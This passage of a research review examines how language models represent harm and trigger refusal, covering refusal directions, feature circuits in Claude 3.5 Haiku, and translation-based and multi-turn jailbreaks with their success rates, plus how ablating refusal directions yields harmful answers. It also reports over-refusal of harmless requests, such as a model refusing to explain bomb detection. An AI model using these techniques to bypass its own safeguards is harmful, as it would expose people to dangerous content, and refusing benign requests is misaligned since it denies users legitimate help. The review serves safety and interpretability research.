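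When Chang and colleagues compared only prompts with the same last token, models from different pretraining runs still ranked the prompts similarly for 21 of the 25 data selections, with an average correlation of 0.74. The remaining agreement could reflect harm, topic or some other feature of the prompt.

The finding weakens any conclusion that rests on harm scores alone, and anyone who reads harm from a single token should first check how the prompts end. But it doesn't overturn Zhao and colleagues' results, which came from larger models. It isn't obvious how a vector that encoded only final punctuation could turn "No" into "Certainly".

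The refusal direction had the same problem, but to a lesser degree. The instruction's last token explained 19 to 57 per cent of the variation in refusal scores at the end of the full prompt.

### Several refusal directions

Models also decline requests that are too vague or beyond their abilities. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed directions for 11 categories of prompt that models decline, including hate speech, help with crime, incomplete questions and requests for images or audio.

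Many of the directions differed substantially. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine was 0.92 between the directions for hate speech and crime, but only 0.40 between those for crime and incomplete questions. Even so, steering with any direction had nearly the same effect on refusal rates. On a test set where the unsteered model refused half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones, every direction raised both rates to at least 92 per cent. The reason the model gave for refusing varied with the direction, and could be illegality, its lack of a body or missing information.

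The similarity is partly due to strong steering. At moderate strengths, the safety-related directions raised refusal faster than the others, and refusal rates converged only when nearly everything was refused.

Removing directions showed a bigger difference. In Gemma, removing any one category's direction turned at most 14 per cent of refusals into answers. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of categories turned an average of 79 per cent into answers when the mixture was chosen by the most successful method. With the same method, the average was 66 per cent in Llama-3-8B and 51 per cent in Qwen-7B. Arditi and colleagues also drew their harmful prompts from several collections, which may be why a single direction worked so well for them.

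If the categories mostly concerned different topics, their directions might reflect topic rather than the type of refusal. To check this, Joad and colleagues had a language model label each prompt's topic without seeing its category. Every category covered many topics. Politics and law appeared in all 11 categories, and technology and health in 10 each. Topic alone is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between directions, but the mix of topics varied between categories and could explain some of the differences.

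The researchers also ran six experiments that varied the type of refusal while keeping the topic the same, including the one that led Gemma to cite inability more often. In each, a language model rewrote the 32 prompts used to build a direction so that they would invite a different kind of refusal. The researchers then rebuilt the direction from the new prompts and used it to steer Gemma on 50 harmful requests.

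| Original prompts | Rewritten as | Intended reason given, no steering | Intended reason given, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Beyond the model's abilities | 6 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Harmful | Too vague | 14 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| Harmful | Unsupported medium | 6 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Too vague | Harmful | 26 of 50 | 33 of 50 |
| Beyond the model's abilities | Harmful | 26 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
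| Unsupported medium | Harmful | 26 of 50 | 30 of 50 |

Only the change from 6 to 26 is large. The increases in the last three rows are small enough that they could be due to chance. There was also no comparison with the original directions, so some of each change might come from strong steering in general. That is less likely for the large change, because equally strong steering in the unsupported-medium row didn't increase refusals that cited inability.

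Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions mainly track the reason for refusal, and that this reason can be separated from topic. The one large effect supports this conclusion, but they acknowledge that the separation is partial. They suggest that a recognisably harmful request still gets a safety refusal however someone rephrases it.

### Matched requests and a severity ladder

Reblitz-Richardson studied refusal using matched pairs of requests, some of which match in topic more closely than others. In one example pair, both requests concern an employer's money, but one is for help embezzling it and the other for help handling it honestly. Other pairs match less closely, such as one that contrasts making a toxin with storing cleaning chemicals.

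He copied activations from one request's run into the other's (patching). He copied only the part that lay along directions related to morality, which he had computed from stories and everyday judgements, and gradually increased the number of directions. The table gives the results for 42 pairs in OLMo-3, as a share of the effect of copying the full activations.

| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
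|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying a single harm direction had an effect of 0.33 on refusal, at least as large as the effect of copying all 16 moral directions. This is his main evidence for describing refusal in OLMo-3 as "harm-keyed", or dependent on a narrow harm signal. The levelling-off appeared in both batches of pairs. But his confidence interval for the difference between judgement and refusal ran from −0.07 to 0.39, so the data don't rule out that the two respond equally.

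The other models didn't all behave this way. In Llama-3.1, moral directions had nearly the same effect on refusal (0.85) as on judgement (0.79), and the single harm direction had a smaller effect (0.59). The result for Qwen2.5 was unclear. Removing the refusal direction barely changed OLMo-3's accuracy on moral judgement, which went from 75 to 73 per cent, but it lowered Llama-3.1's from 75 to 60 per cent. Refusal and judgement are therefore much more clearly separated in OLMo-3 than in Llama-3.1.

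Reblitz-Richardson also wrote severity ladders, each a series of similar requests with steadily worse intent. One began with a monthly budget and ended with laundering the proceeds of a crime. If refusal depended strongly on intent, models should have refused more often as the intent got worse. OLMo-3 refused only about 17 per cent of the most severe requests, whereas Llama-3.1 refused 9 of 10 harmful ones.

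OLMo-3's result resembles rule A. Money is an ordinary topic, so a model that gives intent little weight would rarely refuse requests about it, however bad they became. Reblitz-Richardson similarly takes the result to suggest that refusal responds to surface signs of harm. But OLMo-3 refuses so rarely that there are few differences to measure, which is a problem because the most detailed causal evidence comes from this model.

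### Requests read as harmful and still answered

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, a model should sometimes represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) found many such cases in a study of models that skip some of their layers to save computation. On one set of jailbreak prompts, ordinary Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 8 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent for a version that skipped layers.

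Probes for harm trained at each layer reached an AUROC of 0.946 by layer 16 of 32. Of 200 harmful prompts, 62 scored on the harmful side of the boundary at layer 20 but still got a harmful answer.

Li and Harris then changed whether a single later layer ran while the model read the prompt. In six cases, skipping a layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer, and in one case, running a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal. Another 170 refusals stayed refusals after the change. So later computation can determine whether the model refuses after harm has become readable, although most refusals didn't depend on any one layer.

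Li and Harris also transferred an activation between two requests on the same topic. One asked for a tutorial that teaches developers to find and repair authentication vulnerabilities, and the other for a tutorial that teaches attackers to exploit them. They replaced the harmless request's last-token activation at layer 16 with the harmful request's. The model first stated that it wasn't capable of providing tutorials, then outlined how to repair the vulnerabilities. A random replacement of the same size didn't produce the refusal-like opening.

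Both requests had the same topic, so the transferred activation probably carried information about the action or its harmfulness. It affected the decision to refuse without making the model write about attacks. This is the most direct illustration of the separation that the composition view requires, but it is only one example, and the requests also differed in who the tutorial was for.

The 62 answered prompts are harder to interpret. Layer-skipping models fail more often than ordinary ones, so the proportion may be different in ordinary models. A probe can also give a prompt a high score because its topic is dangerous, even if the model has misread the action. So for some of the 62, the model may have failed to combine topic and intent, rather than failed to act on a correct judgement.

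### What do jailbreaks suppress?

Arditi and colleagues had already found that adversarial suffixes, strings that attackers add to the end of a request, stop the refusal direction from spreading across the tokens of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues found the harm signal largely intact under some jailbreaks and concluded that these attacks suppress only refusal.

*HARC* describes jailbreaks as suppressing both signals before the model starts to answer, though classes of attack differ in how much they suppress each. This may conflict less than it seems to with the account from Zhao and colleagues, who made their claim only about certain jailbreaks. Both accounts could also be true of the same jailbreak. Suppose a direct request has a harm score of 2, the boundary between harmful and harmless is 1, and a jailbreak reduces the score to 1.4. The jailbreak has suppressed the harm signal, but the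 score is still above the boundary, so the model still represents the request as harmful.

Chang and colleagues provide the strongest causal evidence about the refusal signal. Two of their models from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same jailbreaks, with a correlation of 0.98. For models from different runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.81. For each prompt, they set the refusal signal in a model from one run to its level in a model from another run. This raised the correlation between the two models' failures about halfway from 0.81 to 0.98. When they assigned the same values to the wrong prompts, the two models became less alike than before.

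The strength of the refusal signal therefore helps determine which jailbreaks succeed. But a jailbreak that made a request seem less harmful would presumably weaken the refusal signal too, so the experiment can't show where the weakening starts. Harm scores had almost no relationship with which jailbreaks worked, but they mostly reflected the last token, so this result doesn't clearly support Zhao and colleagues.

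Measuring the harm score at the last token is a problem for jailbreaks, because many of them add text after the harmful request. The score could then change just because the prompt ends differently. A fair comparison would use the same ending for the direct request and the jailbreak.

Results are also ambiguous if the harm direction depends heavily on topic. Suppose a jailbreak disguises a request for bomb-making instructions but leaves the bomb obvious. The direction would still give a high score. Under rule B, the model would have failed to recognise the intent, but an experimenter might conclude from the score that it recognised the harm and failed to refuse.

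Disguising both requests in a matched pair the same way could distinguish between these explanations. If the disguise hides the intent, the harm scores for "make a bomb" and "detect a bomb" should move closer together but stay above the scores for requests about bread. If it suppresses only refusal, the gap between the two bomb requests' harm scores should stay the same.

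## Feature and circuit studies: how a model combines "make" with "bomb"

In steering experiments, researchers change one direction in a model's activations and measure the effect on its answer. Circuit studies aim to identify the steps in between. For the composition view, the important step is where the model would combine information about the action with information about the topic. The model might form a signal specific to making a bomb, or the word "bomb" might trigger refusal directly.

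### Features and attribution graphs

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation z as a sum of "features", which are vectors from a large learned dictionary:

z = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a feature and each f is its strength, which is zero for nearly all features on any given token. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is the part of the activation that the dictionary misses. Researchers usually name a feature after the texts that activate it most.

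An attribution graph shows how features affect each other on a single prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in October 2024. They used a related technique to train a substitute with 30 million features for the model's MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. The graph's nodes are features, and its edges estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the next word. Uninterpretable "error nodes" account for the difference between the substitute and the real model. Because the graph describes the substitute, the researchers treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by strengthening or suppressing features in Haiku itself.

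### A signal for making a bomb

Haiku refuses a direct question about how to make a bomb, and its refusals usually begin with "I". Lindsey and colleagues traced what caused that first word. The word "bomb" activated features for bombs and weapons. Together with "make", these activated features for making a bomb, which then activated features for dangerous weapon requests. Those activated features for harmful requests and refusals, which led the model to output "I".

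The "making a bomb" features correspond to the interaction term ta in the toy model, since they depend on the topic and the action together. They also make the contrast between separate parts and memorised pairings less sharp, because Haiku seems to have both. It seems to represent "bomb" and "make" separately, then combine them into a signal specific to that pair. A model that depends on such signals could fail to detect a dangerous pairing if it never learned a signal for it.

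Lindsey and colleagues also estimated how features connect across prompts in general. Features for particular harms, such as backdoors in the context of hacking, feed into features that respond to many kinds of harmful request. The specific features activate mostly on ordinary text like that used in pretraining, while the general ones typically activate in conversations where a user asks for something harmful. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that a model learns about separate kinds of harm during pretraining, and that fine-tuning then connects them to general "harmful request" features.

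The shortage of refusal features supports this only weakly, because a dictionary learns only features that its training text activates, and pretraining text presumably contains few refusals. But Llorente-Saguer found a harm direction in base models, which is consistent with the first half of the explanation.

This wiring could produce either toy rule, depending on which specific harm feeds the general features. If it is "bomb", the model will refuse by topic, as under rule A. If it is "making a bomb", the model will refuse only when "make" and "bomb" are combined.

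### A jailbreak that kept the parts separate

Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak that asked how to make a bomb but hid the word "bomb" in a word puzzle. Haiku solved the puzzle, wrote the first sentence of an answer, and then refused to continue.

The graph suggests that Haiku worked out the puzzle's letters in parallel and didn't combine them into the concept of a bomb until the word appeared in its own output. That explains why it didn't refuse at the start, but not why it continued after writing "bomb".

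By then, features for bombs and for a "how to" request were active, but the "make a bomb" features were not active on that word. The researchers found only two plausible features for harmful requests or refusals there, at about 30 and 10 per cent of their maximum activation on the direct question. They hypothesised that Haiku's attention heads, which move information between tokens, had failed to connect the topic with the request for instructions. The "make a bomb" features became active only after Haiku had written a phrase about making a bomb, and it refused at the next sentence.

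To test this, they activated one "make a bomb" feature on the word "bomb", at ten times the strength it naturally reached later. This activated harmful-request features and could make Haiku refuse immediately. They also tried features that respond to "bomb" in more general contexts. Across a range of strengths, these raised the probability of refusal from almost nothing to at most 6 per cent, and never made it the most likely response.

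The second result is more informative about the toy rules. Under any additive rule that gives weight to the topic, a strong enough topic signal passes the threshold by itself. Rule B's threshold is 1.5, so raising t to 1.6 should cause a refusal even when a is 0. Strongly steering the general features didn't cause a refusal in Haiku, which suggests that the refusal under study depended on an interaction. But very strong steering can distort a model in other ways, so this result isn't conclusive.

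The jailbreak also differs from the paraphrase in the toy model, which worked by weakening the reading of intent. Haiku had detected both parts of the request, but the step that combines them failed.

### The word spelled out in letters

In April 2025, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey described a related prompt in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. The prompt spelled out "bomb" as separate letters, and Haiku refused it. Chen and Lindsey had meant to use it as a baseline for the successful jailbreak and expected the two graphs to differ only slightly.

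Haiku combined the letters into the word "bomb", but the graph contained no features that seemed specific to making a bomb. Features for "bomb" led directly to features for harmful requests, and "make" contributed very little. If the graph was right, replacing "make" with "detect" should not change the response. Haiku did refuse the harmless question too, and declined to give advice about creating explosives even though the question was about detecting a bomb.

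| How the word "bomb" appears | Asked how to make one | Asked how to detect one |
|---|---|---|
| Normal spelling | Refused | Answered |
| Spelled out in letters | Refused | Refused |
| Hidden in a word puzzle | Began to answer, then refused | Answered |

This is the most direct test of the composition view, because it changes the action while the topic and the form of the prompt stay the same. The action decides whether Haiku refuses when the word is spelled normally, as under rule B, but makes no difference when the word is spelled out, as under rule A. The same weights produced both patterns, so Haiku must have at least two routes to refusal, one that uses the combination of action and topic and one that uses only the topic.

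The topic alone can't explain the second route, however; something about the spelling must also have helped cause the refusal. One of the "bomb" features was more active on the normally spelled question about detecting a bomb, which Haiku answered, than on the spelled-out request, which it refused. Chen and Lindsey speculate that spelled-out words resemble jailbreaks that Haiku learned to refuse in training, but they found no direct evidence for this. When they traced the harmful-request features back, they mostly reached error nodes. Spelling out a harmless word such as "bread" would have shown whether the format makes Haiku more likely to refuse on any topic or only on dangerous ones.

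With both spellings, Haiku refused to explain how to make a bomb, so someone who counted only refusals of harmful requests would have missed the second route. They might have concluded that Haiku had understood the disguised request, when it had stopped taking account of what the user was asking for.

Chen and Lindsey also traced the word "creating" in the mistaken refusal. It came from the bomb concept and the refusal already under way, not from the user's request. When they suppressed the refusal features, Haiku continued the sentence with "bomb detection" instead. A model's stated reason for refusing can therefore be a plausible way to complete the sentence rather than the actual cause, so studies that infer the cause of a refusal from its wording can get it wrong.

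### How far to trust the graphs

Anthropic asked readers to treat the April results like preliminary experiments shared by a colleague at a lab meeting. The results come from a handful of prompts and one model, which is now two years old. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are the successes. The graphs also hold the model's attention patterns fixed rather than explaining them. This is a serious gap here because the proposed failure in the jailbreak was one of attention, and the "make a bomb" feature caused a refusal only when the researchers let the attention patterns change.

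Feature labels are another weak point, because the argument depends on telling a "bomb" feature from a "make a bomb" feature. In the public examples, some features that Chen and Lindsey had labelled "bomb" or "harmful request" seemed to be specifically about making bombs. When they tried more varied prompts, one of these features also fired on usernames containing "bomb" and on the bomb emoji. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, have since automated the grouping and description of features, and used their method to find groups responsible for a harmful-advice jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B. Automation makes the labels more consistent, but they can still mislead if the example texts are too narrow.

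### Combining through attention

Later work on Haiku looked at attention, which scores each pair of tokens by taking the dot product of a "query" vector from one and a "key" vector from the other. This multiplies a feature at one token by a feature at another, which gives a transformer a natural way to compute an interaction between them.

The November edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test using 129 questions with two possible answers, all of which Haiku answered correctly. When the researchers added a statement before each question that the user would use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. In 93 per cent of cases, a feature that marks correct answers was still more active on the right answer than on the wrong one, so Haiku usually still had the information.

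The change came from an interaction between features that detected harmful phrases and a single "refuse and redirect" feature, which normally fires when the model offers a safer alternative. Together they lowered attention to the correct answer. Suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93 per cent. Suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct answer didn't reliably help, perhaps because the model assesses harm in many places.

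The base model answered every question correctly even with the harmful statements, so the behaviour appeared only after further training. The question itself stayed the same, so the behaviour is a response to the user's stated purpose. Haiku can evidently combine that purpose with the question's topic and the action it names.

### Harm features and refusal features

In 2025, studies of open models examined more broadly which features drive refusal. In *Finding features causally upstream of refusal*, Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) looked for the early features in Gemma-2-2B that most affect the refusal direction. The model normally answered their three harmless prompts, which were about hugging someone, running an experiment on bacteria, and getting a client to pay. When they strengthened a feature for sexual content, infectious disease or scams, respectively, the model refused and gave a reason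 that matched the feature.

A topic-like signal was enough here, whereas general "bomb" features had not been in Haiku. But the researchers hand-picked prompts close to the border of refusal, where a small increase in an additive score could change the outcome. Some of the features, such as the one for scams, also represent a harmful act as much as a topic.

*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) separated features that mattered for refusal in all seven categories of harm, which it called refusal features, from those that mattered only in some, which it called harm features. Setting the harm features to negative values reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 51 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B. Doing the same to a much larger set of random features reduced it by 5 and 19 per cent respectively. Harm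 features therefore act on refusal features, the same order that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku.

They also compared disguised harmful requests with versions that GPT-4o had rewritten to be openly harmful. The table shows how much the disguise reduced each kind of feature.

| Features | Disguise succeeded: Gemma (%) | Disguise succeeded: Llama (%) | Disguise failed: Gemma (%) | Disguise failed: Llama (%) |
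|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 73 | 40 | 18 | 10 |
| Harm | 49 | 10 | 30 | 5 |

The Llama result fits the account from Zhao and colleagues, while the Gemma result, where both signals fell, is closer to the account in *HARC*. However, Yeo and colleagues began with features that pointed in nearly the same direction as refusal, so some of Gemma's "harm" features may belong to the refusal step. The categories also differ mainly by subject, such as violence or drugs, so a harm feature here might respond to a topic, an action or a combination of the two.

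### Redundant features and interactions

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched the same two models for small sets of features whose removal turned a refusal into a harmful answer. Many of the features in these sets were inactive on the refused prompts. When the researchers removed only the active features, the method worked on far fewer prompts. They concluded that some refusal features are redundant and become active only when others are removed.

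If a model has backup detectors of harm, removing one feature without changing the model's behaviour doesn't prove that the feature was irrelevant, because a backup may have taken over. But in Llama, 74 per cent of the redundant features became active on formatting tokens, and nearly all of those on the token that marks the beginning of the text. Llama processes text from left to right, so its activations at that token can't contain information about the request, and the features that became active there can't be backup detectors of harm. They may instead affect a general tendency to refuse, or reflect a disturbance caused by the removal itself.

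To look for interactions, Prakash and colleagues trained a factorisation machine, a classifier that gives a weight to each feature and to each pair of features:

score = w₀ + Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩xᵢxⱼ

Here x is a feature's activation, and the last sum runs over all pairs of features. Each feature has a short vector v, and the dot product of two features' vectors sets the weight of their interaction. This formula extends the toy rule that includes the term ta to thousands of features.

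The researchers used these vectors to find features related to those already known to matter. In Llama, removing the features they found produced harmful answers to 330 of 372 prompts. Removing features chosen by the weights of an ordinary linear probe did so for only 101. The researchers took this difference as a sign that refusal features interact non-linearly.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the factorisation machine, unlike the probe, started from a list of features that already worked. Both classifiers also learned to separate AdvBench from Alpaca, a task that needs no interaction between topic and intent. The study supports the idea that features work together, but it doesn't show that those features represent an intent like "make" and a topic like "bomb".

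### Circuits in newer models

The 2026 studies cover more recent open models, but they show more about where refusal forms than about what it combines. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) compared sensitive prompts with matched controls in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, using political censorship and harmful requests as test cases. In Qwen3, a "gate" attention head in layer 17 attends to the sensitive word, and later "amplifier" heads strengthen the signal towards refusal. The other two models have a similar arrangement. The same keyword's detection score also varied with its framing, so detection reflects more than the presence of a word.

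The gate is only a small part of the mechanism. Swapping its activations between sensitive and control prompts accounted for about 1 per cent of the measured gap in Qwen3. Phi-4-mini still refused all 30 test prompts after the gate was removed, and still refused 18 after an intervention on 26 heads. MLP layers carry topic-specific signals alongside the attention heads, so a second route like Haiku's is possible.

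Two other studies trace refusal to a single word. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-7B the word for the harmful concept, such as "hack" or "steal", is the main trigger in the earlier layers, and that the signal then passes to the tokens after it. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) identifies "harmful detection heads" using pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "bomb" and a harmless alternative. Such pairs change only the topic, so this method would also select a head that responds only to the word "bomb".

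Refusal circuits for different topics seem to share many components. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports that the circuits for any two of five harm categories in Llama-3.1-8B shared, on average, 57 per cent of their combined components. Two random selections of the same size would share about 11 per cent. Some of the shared components may matter for every prompt. Similarly, *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that MLP layers push towards refusal on both harmful and harmless prompts, while several attention heads do so mainly on harmful ones.

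The best recent evidence for refusal by topic comes from *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. The posts mostly expressed distress and contained no harmful request, so the models had no harmful action to combine with the topic. Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21 to 28 per cent of the posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B with 10 to 19 per cent, while most of the other models nearly always engaged. Goel and colleagues also computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful instructions, leaving out any about suicide or self-harm. This direction still helped predict which posts the models would refuse, and removing it reduced those refusals.

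Different routes may therefore lead to the same final signal. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) disabled 3,000 of about 261,000 connections in Qwen2.5-7B, which removed its tendency to begin a refusal. Restoring only the strength of the refusal direction at layer 15 recovered 94 per cent of that tendency. If a topic route and a combination route both end in a signal like this, its strength can show that a model is about to refuse, but not whether the action influenced the refusal.

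## Translation and altered scripts

Putting a request in the past tense can change what it asks for, so a model that answers may have understood the new question correctly. Translation is a cleaner test because it changes only the language of the request. A request for bomb-making instructions has the same topic, intent and purpose in Zulu as in English. If a model refuses the English version but answers the Zulu one, it either misread the topic or intent, or read both correctly and still didn't refuse.

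If the composition view is right, refusal rates should fall in translation because the model misinterprets the request, and they should fall most in the languages it processes least accurately. This is hard to test cleanly because most experimenters use machine translation, which can garble a request before it reaches the model.

### Single requests, from GPT-4 to current models

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) reported the best-known early result in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*. They used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful AdvBench requests into 12 languages. GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1 per cent of the requests in English, but with 53 per cent in Zulu and 43 per cent in Scots Gaelic, both low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on. It engaged with no more than 15 per cent in any better-resourced language. The paper's headline figure of 79 per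 cent is the share of requests that succeeded in at least one of four low-resource languages.

In Hmong and Guarani, the other two low-resource languages, about two-thirds of GPT-4's replies were unclear, often just naming the language or translating the request into English. The attack therefore worked best in languages that GPT-4 could read well enough to answer requests but too poorly to refuse them.

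In a few of the unclear replies, GPT-4 seems to have missed half of the request. When asked to release a virus, it sometimes explained what a virus is, as if it had understood the topic but not the intent. When asked to write a script for hacking, it sometimes took "script" to mean a play and missed the hacking part. These anecdotes are suggestive, but Yong and colleagues didn't count how often each error happened.

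Translating a single request now works much less well than it did in 2023. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (May 2026), Marx and Dunaiski tested seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on 47 prompts in four African languages. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers more than 10 per cent of the time, peaking at 17 per cent in isiZulu. In 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo had given harmful answers to 83 per cent of the Swahili prompts in the same benchmark.

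Those seven models were already old when the study appeared. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) tested newer open models on 200 harmful requests in 60 languages. They also made harmless versions of the requests by filling the same sentence templates with innocent words.

| Model | Unsafe answers, English (%) | Unsafe answers, translated (%) | Harmless versions refused (%) |
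|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |

GPT-OSS still refuses harmful requests when they are translated, but it also refuses nearly a third of the harmless versions, as a model following rule A would. Qwen3.5 resists translation just as well and refuses few of the harmless versions, although it refused 17 per cent on a second set of prompts. Human raters agreed with only 65 per cent of the harmless labels, so some of these refusals may be reasonable. Qwen3.5's results suggest that a model doesn't need to refuse by topic to resist translation.

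An English-language test would be most misleading for Olmo. Reblitz-Richardson suggested that refusal in OLMo-3, a closely related model, responds to surface signs of harm. If he is right, the jump from 0 to 13.7 per cent would be explained by translation removing the English signs.

### Conversations, and the trouble with translation quality

Marx and Dunaiski had much more success with conversations that spread a harmful aim over several turns. They took 55 conversations from a collection that had already jailbroken other models and sent them in English or in machine translation. Separately, they asked human testers to pursue the same aims, correcting the translated opening message and adapting to the model's replies.

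| Language | Fixed script, harmful (%) | Human tester, harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7 | 88.1 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4 | 89.4 |
| Swahili | 62.3 | 63.3 |
| isiZulu | 49.1 | 61.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7 | 58.0 |

The fixed scripts worked best in English, so their success didn't come from using another language. In isiZulu and isiXhosa, success rates were lower and more replies were irrelevant or nonsensical. Success also correlated strongly with translation quality (r between 0.87 and 0.92, depending on the measure). A low rate of harmful answers can therefore mean the model never understood the request. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, call this "safety-by-failure". They found it in models that take both images and text, which gave fewer unsafe answers outside English but almost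 never refused.

Marx and Dunaiski cite the gains from human testers in isiZulu and isiXhosa as evidence for their conclusion that translation quality decides whether an attack succeeds. Those gains were 12 to 13 points, but human testers gained 15 points in English, where there was no translation to repair. The testers' ability to adapt to the model's replies could account for all of the gains in isiZulu and isiXhosa.

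A much larger study found little effect of translation quality. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, collected 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations of commercial models in ten languages. They fitted a model from educational testing, in which the chance of a safe response is

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

Here σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1, θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the language. On the other side, β is how hard the prompt is in English, γ is the extra difficulty of the language, and τ is any extra difficulty specific to this prompt in this language. The weight α reflects how well the prompt separates safe models from unsafe ones. Translation quality explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in τ, although a few severe mistranslations produced extreme values. This doesn't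 flatly contradict Marx and Dunaiski, who compared whole languages over long conversations, where small errors have more chances to derail the exchange.

Zhang and colleagues also found 22 configurations that were least safe in English. They include all 16 versions of Grok, which together gave unsafe answers to 22 per cent of prompts in English and 12 per cent in Bengali. Incomprehension explains little of this difference, since it accounted for only about 2 per cent of Grok's responses. The result is hard to reconcile with the composition view, because if Grok reads Bengali less well than English, both toy rules predict fewer refusals in Bengali. To fit the data, the rules would need a lower threshold for unfamiliar languages.

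### A refusal direction that crosses languages

When a model refuses a harmful request in English but complies with its translation, the step that produces refusal might be missing in the other language, or present but not triggered. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested this by computing a refusal direction from English prompts as a difference in means, then removing it while models answered harmful requests in 14 languages. Compliance rose sharply in all of them. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well, typically raising compliance to around 90 per cent or more.

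Yoruba was the exception. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 83 per cent of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 2 per cent of those in English. Adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B stopped nearly all compliance in most languages, but in Yoruba it only reduced compliance from 58 to 28 per cent.

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining jailbreaks to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English. They measured separation with a silhouette score, which is higher when the two groups form tight clusters that are far apart. In Llama the score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German. German had the lowest score of the three, yet Llama complied with only 3.5 per cent of the German requests, so separation alone can't explain which languages fail.

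Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in the set. In October 2026, Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. Because the model already complied with most requests in Bashkir and Tajik, she measured each effect as a share of the room left for it:

Δ = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

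For example, removing the English direction raised compliance in Tajik from 92.0 to 99.1 per cent, which gives 0.071 / 0.080, or about 0.89.

| Language | Compliance before (%) | After removing the English direction (%) | After adding the English direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 100 | – |
| Belarusian | 25 | 100 | 1 |
| Bashkir | 88 | 98 | 41 |
| Tajik | 92 | 99 | 43 |

Belarusian behaved much like English, both as a source of directions and as a target. The Bashkir direction had almost no effect on English (Δ = 0.01). Ivanova concludes that transfer is a matter of degree, and that directions from badly protected languages fail on every target. The Tajik direction did better than that in her own figures. Removing it raised compliance from 25 to 72 per cent in Belarusian (Δ = 0.63) and from 5 to 33 per cent in English.

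A weak direction from Bashkir isn't very surprising, because there is little refusal to measure in a model that refuses only 12 per cent of harmful requests. The search may also have used too early a layer, since the Bashkir signal most resembled the English one several layers later. The evidence comes from one model and from machine translations that Ivanova checked using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi.

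Adding the English refusal direction restored refusals for about half of the Bashkir and Tajik requests, so the mechanism for refusing works at least partly in those languages. This is weak evidence about whether the model recognised the requests as harmful, because adding a refusal direction makes models refuse harmless requests too.

### Readable harm, low scores

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, tested whether models recognise harm in their internal representations. Across 23 languages and three models, refusal of harmful requests fell from 88 per cent in high-resource languages to 44 per cent in low-resource ones. They derived a harm direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the others. In most languages, the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above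 0.85, even where the model rarely refused. They conclude that the models usually represent the harm but fail to act on it.

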